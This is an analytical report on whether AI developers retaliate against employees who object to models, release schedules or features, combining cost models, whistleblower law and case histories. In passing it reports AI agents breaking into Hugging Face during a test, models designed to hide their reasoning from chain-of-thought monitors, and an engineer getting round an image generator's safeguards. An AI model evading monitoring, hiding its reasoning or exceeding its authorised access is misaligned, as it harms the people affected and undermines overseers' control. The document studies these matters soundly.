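Most contracts matter little to a company as large as Anthropic. A customer who spends $10 million a year is among its 250 or so largest, but brings in only about 0.015% of its revenue. When Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models, the Defense Department labelled it a national security risk and barred it as a supplier, but Anthropic has still grown very quickly. The dispute also shows that revenue is an incomplete measure of a contract's importance, since Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could bring political backlash.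 A contract with one of the five largest customers would matter more to the company than a release date.

It is hardest to say how much a company depends on its test documentation. An employee who complains that a safety report leaves out a bad result is asking for a few pages of corrections, which take very little work. But if the corrected report showed that the model had failed a test the company had promised it would pass, the company might have to postpone the release. In that case, it would depend on the omission as much as on the release date.

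The release date could move up or down the ranking within weeks, depending on whether a rival is about to overtake the developer.

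## What does the argument predict when a safety objection targets a model or its release?

The ranking of what employees might criticize estimates how much a developer would lose by giving in to each criticism. It also predicts how the developer treats the critic only if Near and Miceli's argument extends to lawful decisions, because training or releasing a risky model often breaks no law.

### From wrongdoing to lawful decisions

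Near and Miceli did not count attempts to change legitimate actions as whistleblowing, and Proposition 9 concerns an organization's "wrongful behavior". Their model therefore covers an engineer who asks to delay a June release because they think it is immoral, but not a colleague who asks for the same delay only because they think a July release would be safer.

The main reason to extend the argument to the engineer is that the company would lose the same amount by agreeing with either critic. The company gains from punishing a critic when (p0 − p1) × V exceeds R, and V, the loss from stopping the practice, doesn't depend on the law or on the critic's moral views. The passage leading up to Proposition 9 is also worded more broadly than the proposition itself. It concerns the organization's dependence on the "questioned activity", which could be a release date as well as a bribe.

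A company may even resist harder when the practice is lawful. Near and Miceli expected some organizations to give up a practice they depend on for fear of lawsuits. A company that is breaking no law has less to fear, although people harmed by its product may still sue.

One reason the argument may not extend to safety objections is that managers may see them as ordinary disagreement. Product teams often argue about dates, and an employee who wants another month of testing is not accusing anybody of a crime. Her managers won't face prosecution if she turns out to be right, so they have less personal reason to silence her. She may also accept being overruled. Managers would then often refuse such requests but rarely punish the employees who make them.

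The objector also has less outside support. Near and Miceli reasoned that a complaint will change nothing unless some powerful people also see the conduct as wrong. An employee who finds forged bank accounts can take the evidence to a regulator, but one who thinks a lawful release is too risky has no violation to report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in whistleblower law in a 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet.

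Weak outside support makes the critic less likely to succeed, so managers gain less by punishing her, but it also makes punishing her cheaper. Suppose that, in the earlier example, weak support halves the critic's chances, to 5% if managers leave her alone and 2% if they punish her, but cuts the cost of punishment from $3 million to $1 million. Punishment would then pay for any practice worth more than about $33 million, down from $50 million. An employee who objects to something lawful could therefore be in more danger of retaliation than one who reports a crime.

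The argument therefore gives little idea of how often developers punish critics of lawful decisions. It still predicts that, other things being equal, a company will treat critics of its flagship model worse than critics of something it could easily change.

### Four objections

Suppose a developer with a $70 billion run rate has four critics. The first wants it to cancel its next flagship model, the second wants the release delayed by a month, and the third wants the model to refuse hacking requests for its first month. The fourth wants a peripheral policy changed, such as how long the company keeps testers' notes.

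In the table, the first three losses are the earlier estimates for such a developer, and the fourth is a guess at the cost of staff time. The chances of refusal are also guesses, and they rise with the loss because managers should refuse more often when they have more to lose. Punishing a critic costs $3 million and cuts her chance of success by 60%, the same proportion as before.

| The critic wants the company to | Loss if it agrees | Chance that managers refuse | Expected saving from punishing her | Chance and likely form of punishment |
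|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the model | $28 billion | 99.9% | $16.8 million | Uncertain: managers ignore her while she is alone, and remove her from the project if others join her |
| Delay it by a month | $580 million | 95% | $17.4 million | Highest: loss of access or reassignment before the release |
| Block a feature for a month | $29 million | 80% | $3.5 million | Low: a poor appraisal at most |
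| Change a peripheral policy | $1 million | 50% | $0.3 million | Very low |

An employee who wants a model cancelled threatens 48 times as much revenue as one who wants it delayed, but the company gains about as much from punishing either, because managers are almost certain to refuse a cancellation. Proposition 9 predicts both more refusal and more retaliation when dependence is high. But the surer a company is to refuse, the less it gains from retaliating, which may be why Boeing didn't retaliate against Ed Pierson.

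The prediction for the cancelled model is the least certain of the four. If the critic had a 1% chance of success, punishing her would save an expected $168 million. If she had a 0.01% chance, it would save $1.7 million, which is less than the cost of punishing her. Her chance depends largely on who agrees with her. Managers might tolerate a lone researcher who calls for an end to a training run, but she could seriously threaten the company's plans if she had 200 signatures on a petition or the support of one director.

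The surveys found more retaliation against critics who lacked support, probably because punishing a critic with supporters does a firm more harm. With $28 billion at stake, that extra harm might not matter much. So support could protect the critic of a flagship model or endanger her, and we can't tell which from the argument.

The argument predicts that an employee who wants to delay a release is mainly at risk of retaliation in the weeks before the release and in the months after an accident. Before the release, managers have reason to keep her quiet because her objection could delay it. Once the model is out, they have little reason to punish her unless it hurts somebody. She would then be a witness who could prove that the company had been warned, as Roger Boisjoly was after *Challenger*.

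Punishing the employee who criticizes the feature gains the company only slightly more than it loses, and the company would lose more than it gained if she were hard to replace. It has more reason to punish her if she wants the feature removed permanently, because losing $29 million a month would add up to about $350 million in a year, which is closer to the cost of a delay.

### Why the punishment may be quiet

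The table assumes one kind of punishment with one cost, but managers can choose. Suppose they have two ways to punish the employee who wants the delay. Dismissing her costs $3 million and cuts her chance of success from 5% to 2%. Taking away her access to the model's test results costs $0.5 million and cuts her chance to 3%, because she can no longer support her case with new evidence.

If she stays quiet either way, dismissing her saves a net $14.4 million and taking away her access saves $11.1 million. But once dismissed, she has less to lose by going to the press. If publicity would raise the chance of a delay to 15%, managers do better to take away her access if they think dismissal has more than about a 4% chance of causing that publicity. If they put that chance at 25%, dismissing her is worse than leaving her alone.

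Quiet punishment has other advantages for a company. An employee who stays is not working for a rival, and she may keep her objections to herself while she waits for her shares to vest (become hers to keep). Managers can also explain a transfer without mentioning her. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is hard to prove even after a dismissal. It must be harder to prove when the employee still has her job and salary.

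Dissolving a team silences several critics at once and removes the positions from which later objections would come. It also makes it hard for any one member to show that managers targeted her. But the company loses the team's work, so under the resource-dependence argument it would do this mainly when it expects the same objections before every new model.

These quiet measures are also the most likely to have an innocent explanation. A manager might reasonably choose someone else to run a launch if the engineer in charge thinks the model shouldn't be released. Developers restrict access to their models because they fear theft, and fast-growing companies reorganize often. To recognize retaliation, an outsider would have to know whether similar colleagues who hadn't objected also lost their access or their team.

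### Who objects, and to whom

Managers and directors are more likely to believe a safety tester than a salesperson about whether a model is dangerous. Her finding may also be awkward to ignore, because California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. If these advantages give her a 10% chance of winning a month's delay, punishing her saves the firm an expected $34.8 million, twice the earlier figure.

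On the other hand, raising such objections is her job, so it doesn't challenge anyone's authority. Managers can also weaken her objections without harming her, for example by allowing less time for tests or giving another team the final decision. As at Boeing, such pressure isn't retaliation, but it may keep a dangerous product on schedule just as effectively.

It is hard to say how much a developer depends on its safety staff. The developer needs someone to test a model before release, but it may not need the particular tester who keeps failing the model. An engineer who knows how to train the models is probably harder to replace, and managers may think her less expert on safety. The company would then have less to gain and more to lose by punishing her, so she should be the critic least likely to be punished. A recruiter who objects would be easy to replace, but managers might not think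 her worth punishing.

A company has more to lose when an employee takes an objection outside it. Even a 1% fall in a valuation like Anthropic's is about 26 times the cost of a month's delay. Punishing the employee can't undo what she has disclosed, but it may stop her disclosing more and warn her colleagues. It is also easier to justify, because the company can say it dismissed her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The argument therefore predicts quiet punishment for objections raised inside the company, and dismissal or legal action for those taken outside.

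### Whether the law would protect an objection to a lawful release

A law against retaliation raises R, what a firm stands to lose by punishing an employee, but only for the employees and objections it covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to allege that the company broke any law.

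SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. Suppose a tester tells her manager that the model due out in June would give people such help. SB 53 protects her even if the release is lawful. It would not protect a tester who feared that the model would worsen the mental illness of thousands of users one at a time, because no single incident would be large enough.

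The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Reports to a newspaper do not qualify. An engineer outside the safety staff has to rely on an older section of the state's labor code, which protects employees who report violations of law.

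SB 53 also makes some otherwise lawful releases unlawful. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework requires a certain test before every release and the schedule leaves no time for it, any engineer can report a likely violation. The company could instead change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for breaking the framework is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of what a month's delay would cost.

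The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. Besides violations of federal law, they could report a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Many objections to a lawful release could fit that description. The bill would forbid reprisals such as dismissal and harassment, as well as discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment, which might include taking away access.

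Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. Under the current wording, an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded badly to it, and the company could offer almost any response as a defence. This matters a great deal for release dates because a developer has nearly always done some testing and added some safeguards, and the objector and her managers usually disagree about whether they are enough.

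They also point out that the bill leaves out violations of state law, so it would not protect an employee who reported only that her company had broken its framework under SB 53. It also would not protect researchers at outside organizations that test models for a developer without a paid contract. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on November 5, 2026.

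The EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report infringements of the AI Act since August 2, 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*; eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission began enforcement the same day (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The protection would not cover an objection to a release that complies with the Act. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and an employee could argue that a rushed release breaks that duty.

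| Law | Safety tester fears a catastrophe from a lawful release | Engineer outside safety fears the same | Either fears harm to users one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Protected | Not protected, unless she reports a violation of law | Not protected, unless she reports a violation of law |
| EU Directive, for AI Act reports (in force) | Only if she reports an infringement | Only if she reports an infringement | Only if she reports an infringement |
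| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Protected if she reasonably believes the response inadequate | Same | Probably the same, if the danger is substantial and specific |

Even a protected report may come too late to affect a release. According to eucrim, whistleblowers who use the EU's reporting tool should hear within 14 working days whether the AI Office can handle the case, and within three months, or exceptionally six, what it has done. An employee who reports a release planned for next month will probably hear the outcome after customers have the model.

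### How much these laws raise the cost of punishing

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to how the company treated her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief before the case is decided. Managers who want to retaliate therefore have more reason to do it in a way that doesn't look like retaliation, such as through a reorganization they had already been considering.

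The US bill would award reinstatement, twice the lost pay, and damages including legal costs. An employee with a salary of $1 million who was out of work for two years would receive $4 million before interest and legal costs. If managers thought she had a one in four chance of winning, this would add about $1 million to the cost of punishing her, compared with a saving of $17.4 million if she was asking for a month's delay. Compensation for lost shares would add much more, since a senior employee's shares may be worth many times her salary. But Gitau and colleagues note that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled, and they want the bill to cover those shares explicitly.

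They also propose a fine for retaliation of up to 1% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year. For Anthropic in 2026, the maximum would be $46 million, based on its much lower 2025 revenue. For a developer that earned $70 billion the year before, the maximum would be $700 million. A 3% chance of paying that amount would add $21 million to the expected cost of punishing a critic, which is more than the developer would save by punishing any of the four critics in the example. Because the fine grows with revenue, it roughly keeps up with what the company stands to lose from a delay.

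Near and colleagues' 1993 review of earlier studies found that organizations' own procedures did more than the law to encourage whistleblowing. They called legal sanctions "singularly unsuccessful" at this but still recommended having both procedures and laws.

The evidence for the internal procedures came from people whose jobs required them to report wrongdoing. They may have done better because their managers expected reports from them, whatever procedure they used. If so, the finding would apply to a developer's safety testers but not to its other employees. Those studies also covered laws different from SB 53, so they can't show that SB 53 will fail.

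An internal procedure has a clear advantage for someone who objects to a lawful release, because a company can agree to hear objections that no law covers. For instance, it might promise not to release a model until the board has read the safety team's objections. But managers can withdraw such a promise when it hurts the business, and they will be most tempted to do so just before an important release.

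SB 53 combines the two approaches by requiring large developers to set up an internal procedure. Covered employees must be able to report anonymously and receive monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, unless a report accuses them of wrongdoing. Directors would then hear from critics without relying on the accused executives, as WorldCom's directors heard from Cynthia Cooper. But a quarterly summary could easily arrive after a disputed release, and a company that sets up a procedure only because the law requires it may use it less willingly than the organizations in the older studies used theirs.

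Congress may also replace the California law. The proposed FRONTIER Act would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its supporters were hoping for a hearing in November.

### What would count against the argument

Supporters of this argument could make almost any record fit it afterwards. They could attribute a dismissal to the firm's dependence on what the employee criticized, and an absence of dismissals to quiet punishment or to employees being too frightened to object. It therefore helps to decide in advance what evidence would count against the argument.

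The strongest evidence against the argument would be that developers punish employees who criticize side contracts or office policies as often and as harshly as those who criticize flagship models and release dates. If the two groups were also equally hard to replace and equally likely to have gone outside the company, the company's dependence on the criticized practice would not help explain the retaliation.

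The argument would also be weaker if firms treated critics according to where they raised an objection rather than what it was about. Critics who objected internally would then keep their jobs and access even when they attacked the main product, while critics who went to the press would lose their jobs whatever they had talked about. That pattern would suggest that managers are defending their authority or their secrets.

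The refusal half of Proposition 9 would be doubtful if developers often agreed to expensive delays because employees objected, even when a rival was about to take the lead, and if those employees kept their access and were promoted at the usual rate.

The argument also predicts that employees who object to release dates will lose access more often in the weeks before a release, and most often when a rival is close behind. A constant rate throughout the year would weaken the argument. Comparing Alphabet or Meta with OpenAI or Anthropic is a poorer test, because the people who decide how to treat a critic may have as much at stake at one firm as at another.

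## What has happened to AI employees who objected to core products or schedules?

Since 2020 several AI companies have dismissed employees who had objected to a main product or to how the company was developing it, each time giving another reason. Companies have also dismissed critics of a minor feature and of a small contract. They have ignored some objections to a release schedule, with no reported punishment of the employees who raised them. These cases give the resource-dependence argument little support, but are too few to refute it.

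### A paper on language models at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper about large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous collections of writing. They warned that the models use a lot of energy and reproduce the prejudices in the text they learn from. They urged developers to consider these problems before building larger models, and to select and document the text more carefully.

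In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it, among other requests, and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticize the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper fell short of the company's standards because it left out recent work on reducing energy use and bias.

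Mitchell publicly criticized Google's treatment of Gebru and used a script to search her own work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

The subject was close to Google's main business, since by October 2020 the company was using a language model called BERT to interpret almost every search in English. But Gebru and Mitchell hadn't asked it to stop. They had asked it to select text more carefully, which would have cost very little compared with what search earned. Google therefore depended little on what they wanted changed, unless managers saw a threat to the technology itself. Gebru's conditions and her email had also given managers a reason to be angry that was unrelated to search.

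If Google wanted to draw less attention to the paper, it failed. More than 2,000 of its employees signed a protest. The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it and became far better known than most academic work.

### An image generator at Microsoft

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, found that he could get around the safeguards in the OpenAI image generator used in Microsoft's public Copilot Designer tool. Microsoft told him to report the flaw to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the generator. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him through his manager to take the letter down, and he did. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, asking Microsoft to withdraw Designer until it had better safeguards. Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for such reports. It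 soon blocked some of the image requests he had complained about but kept the tool available.

Designer was a minor product for Microsoft. Jones still worked there when he wrote to the Commission, and the order to delete his letter was the only pressure he described. The resource-dependence argument predicts such mild treatment for critics of peripheral products. His case is harder to reconcile with the rival idea that companies punish anyone who takes a complaint outside.

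### A memo to OpenAI's board

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

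He thought the real reason was a memo to the board warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology. He said the company had already reprimanded him for the memo and told him when it fired him that he would otherwise have received only another warning. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

Better security would have cost money and might have slowed research, but it didn't threaten any model or release. If OpenAI did fire him over the memo, it was more likely because he had challenged his managers' authority by bypassing them than because the company depended on weak security.

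WorldCom's Cynthia Cooper also took her findings to directors, and they protected her. But OpenAI's board had changed by the time the company dismissed Aschenbrenner. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors concerned with the safety of advanced AI had lost their seats in November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him. Taking concerns to the board may protect a critic only while the directors can overrule the chief executive.

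### Resignations and OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded that it was fine if safety work delayed releases.

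Leike did not claim that anyone had punished him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing capacity. Like the pressure on Boeing's safety staff, giving a team less than it needs isn't retaliation. Dissolving the team could have been a quiet way to silence critics, but its two leaders had just left, which is an ordinary reason to reorganize.

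Leike's public criticism was unusual because OpenAI employees who left at that time had a financial reason to keep quiet. The company asked them to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and its terms let it cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, did not sign. The Decoder reported that he said this meant giving up a sum equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still could not speak freely, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

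The terms became public in May 2024. Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's earned shares. The company then released former employees from the agreement. That summer he announced that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling earned shares, according to CapEdge.

The agreements are poor evidence for the resource-dependence argument because they barred former employees from criticizing the company on any subject, not only its core products. But they show how cheaply a company can discourage criticism. Cancelling a departing employee's shares costs far less than dismissing a critic, and OpenAI didn't have to carry out the threat.

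Jacob Coxon chose to leave Anthropic in September 2026, with no sign of retaliation. He had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. In resource-dependence terms, he was objecting to almost everything the two companies depend on. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, and that he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors.

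Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger evidently felt able to agree in public with a critic of the company's whole strategy.

### A robot and an adult feature

Figure AI depended heavily on one kind of product, humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it had fired him that September, days after his most direct written complaints about safety. He said he had warned the chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had fired him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

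The resource-dependence argument predicts severe treatment for someone in Gruendel's position, but a court would have to decide whether he was right about the reason for how he was treated. His case may eventually be more informative than the others because each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents, which might show what managers thought of his work before he complained.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in early January 2026. She led the team that wrote the usage rules for the company's products. She had told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT users create erotica, according to Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*. She feared it would harm users and thought the company could not reliably keep adult material away from teenagers. OpenAI told her the reason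 for her dismissal was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

If OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister for her views, it treated her far more harshly than the argument predicts for someone who criticizes a single feature. Her managers may have valued the feature more highly than an outsider would. A month earlier, OpenAI had declared a "code red" over the success of Google's chatbot, and was planning to earn advertising revenue from users' attention. xAI, a competitor, had already found that looser rules on sexual content kept people using its chatbot.

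Several other employees objected to adult mode, as did members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being. Mint reports no action against any of them. Opposing the feature was therefore probably not enough to get someone dismissed, although a vice president can obstruct a launch more than a researcher can.

### Warnings about OpenAI's test schedule

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures (DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). A spokesperson said the company takes such concerns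 seriously and has internal channels for them.

This is the clearest example of an objection to a schedule, and the executives gave the schedule as their reason for refusing. They knew who had written the emails, but the two employees described no punishment. Like Ed Pierson's managers at Boeing, the executives may have seen no need to punish critics whose requests they could refuse.

Refusing may have been a poor financial decision for OpenAI. By the earlier estimate, a week's delay to improve monitoring would have cost about $0.13 billion, far less than a long interruption to its work. The company later paused training of its most capable models.

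In 2024 employees warned that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Whistleblower Network News reports that five senators then wrote to the company, and that anonymous whistleblowers had also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because they were anonymous, outsiders can't tell how OpenAI treated them.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

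In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had objected to the design of future models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a monitor can read them to catch the model planning something it shouldn't. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve monitors' ability to do this, and later joined OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in the summer of 2026 some AI-company workers discussed models that could reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Balesni said he had discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive.

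On September 1 a news site reported that OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". While looking for the source of the leak, the company's security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with him. OpenAI dismissed all three employees on October 1. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information.

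OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). In a public statement, it said the researchers' open letter left out "a significant breach of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It has not said publicly what the breach was.

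The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but he suspects the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman later said the access itself had not been the problem.

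If Astra did use such a technique, the researchers were objecting to part of the main product. If the technique accounted for half of the 10% that a new model was assumed to add to a $70 billion run rate, giving it up would cost OpenAI $3.5 billion a year, six times as much as delaying a release by a month.

But Balesni wanted an agreement among companies, and OpenAI would lose much less by giving up the technique if its rivals did too. OpenAI's research leaders also said they agreed with the letter about keeping models open to monitoring, and the chief scientist had publicly worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A company has little reason to punish employees for a view its leaders share. However, thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have expressed support for the researchers' recommendations whether or not it meant it.

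OpenAI also depends on keeping its designs secret. Other developers guard theirs too. Anthropic, for example, excluded model architectures when it agreed to give METR's staff wide access to its systems. OpenAI might therefore have dismissed anyone it suspected of passing on a design, whatever their views on safety. In that case, its dependence on secrecy would explain the dismissals, rather than its dependence on the practice the researchers had criticized.

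The way OpenAI treated other employees would help to distinguish these explanations. Korbak says that disappearing messages are considered basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The official reason would look like a pretext if many OpenAI employees use them with outsiders and only critics lost their jobs for it, but genuine if the company also dismissed an engineer with no known views on safety for the same conduct. Signing a petition was evidently not enough to get someone fired. Wang said she was one of 1,386 people who signed a letter asking for slower AI development, and OpenAI would have dismissed many more people if it had punished everyone who signed.

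The investigators may instead have been careless, with nobody intending to punish critics. Balesni said part of him hoped for this, and imagined "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The timing fits the prediction that critics are at greater risk in the months after an accident, when they can act as witnesses. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI dismissed them less than three months after the attack. However, METR had already published its findings in August, so dismissing the two employees could no longer conceal the main facts.

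The three researchers say the dismissals frightened their former colleagues. Nobody has measured this, and the three have an interest in saying it, but it's plausible. The dismissals also brought publicity. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

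### Google's dismissals over a cloud contract

Google's dismissals in 2024 are a useful comparison because they concerned a contract that contributed very little to revenue. On April 16 employees occupied offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. If Google receives half the money over seven years, the contract brings in about $86 million a year, less than 0.03% of its parent company's 2023 revenue.

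If the resource-dependence argument is right, firms should retaliate little over such a contract, yet Google dismissed more people over it than were dismissed in all the other AI cases described here combined. Google said the protesters had physically impeded colleagues' work and kept them out of company facilities. The organizers said some of those dismissed had not taken part, which Google denied.

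The form of the protest probably explains most of the difference. Gebru, Jones and Balesni wrote papers, letters and proposals. The Nimbus protesters stopped other people from working, which an employer can punish openly without much risk of looking petty. Occupying an office also defies the managers who run it, whatever the protest is about. A fairer comparison would involve employees who occupied an office to stop a flagship model, or who criticized Nimbus only in words.

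Google had at least one critic of the second kind, Ariel Koren, a marketing manager who had campaigned against the contract with petitions and letters. In 2021 Google told her to move to Brazil or lose her position. She called this retaliation, but Google's own investigation found none, and the National Labor Relations Board dismissed her complaint. Her case resembles the quiet punishment that the argument predicts for critics of important products, but the contract was unimportant and her retaliation claim failed.

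### How the cases compare

The table lists the cases where the employer's response is at least partly known. The judgements of dependence use the earlier ranking and are based on what the critic asked for, as far as that is clear.

| Critic | Target and dependence | Channel | What followed | Employer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google | Language models: high for the models, low for the care she asked for | Paper, internal email | Lost her job | She resigned (disputed) |
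| Mitchell, Google | The same models, and Gebru's treatment | Paper, public criticism | Dismissed | Moved confidential files (link disputed) |
| Jones, Microsoft | Image tool: low | Internal, then regulators | Told to delete a letter | Has internal channels for reports |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Security: low to moderate | Memo to the board | Dismissed | Leaked information (disputed) |
| Leike, OpenAI | Resources for safety: moderate | Internal, then public | Resigned; team dissolved | Spread the work across the company |
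| Gruendel, Figure | Main robot: high | Internal | Dismissed | Poor performance (disputed) |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Adult feature: low | Internal | Dismissed | Sexual discrimination (disputed) |
| Two unnamed employees, OpenAI | Test schedule: moderate | Email to executives | Executives refused | Tests had to stay on schedule |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, OpenAI | Model design and pace: high | Internal, public and outside researchers | Dismissed | Mishandled information (disputed) |
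| Coxon, Anthropic | The race to build stronger AI: very high | Public, on leaving | Resigned | None needed |
| Nimbus protesters, Google | Cloud contract: very low | Occupation of offices | About 50 dismissed | Disrupted work (some dispute taking part) |

How much the company depended on the criticized practice doesn't separate the critics who lost their jobs from those who kept them. Whether they went outside the company separates them slightly better, since several of those dismissed had criticized their employer in public or dealt with outsiders. But Gruendel and Beiermeister were dismissed after objecting internally, and Jones wrote to a regulator without being fired.

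Accusations of mishandling information are more common. The employers of Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Balesni, Korbak and Wang all made them. AI safety researchers often work with people at other organizations, and the line between a harmless conversation and a leak can be unclear. The accusation is therefore easy to make against a critic and hard for outsiders to assess. If half of a company's safety researchers had at some time used an unapproved app to talk to outside colleagues, a search of three critics' phones would find at least one breach seven times out of eight, whatever the reason for the search.

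### Cases missing from the record

Most of the cases come from OpenAI. It may retaliate more than its competitors, but its former employees may also be more willing to talk, and reporters pay it a lot of attention. A developer with no known cases may treat critics well, or its employees may be too afraid to object.

Agreements that limit what employees can say also hide cases. An OpenAI employee who left on bad terms before May 2024 and signed the exit agreement could not criticize the company without risking her shares. Some former employees may have kept quiet even after the company released them from the agreement, and ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which an employer might do out of consideration for employees or because it has something to hide.

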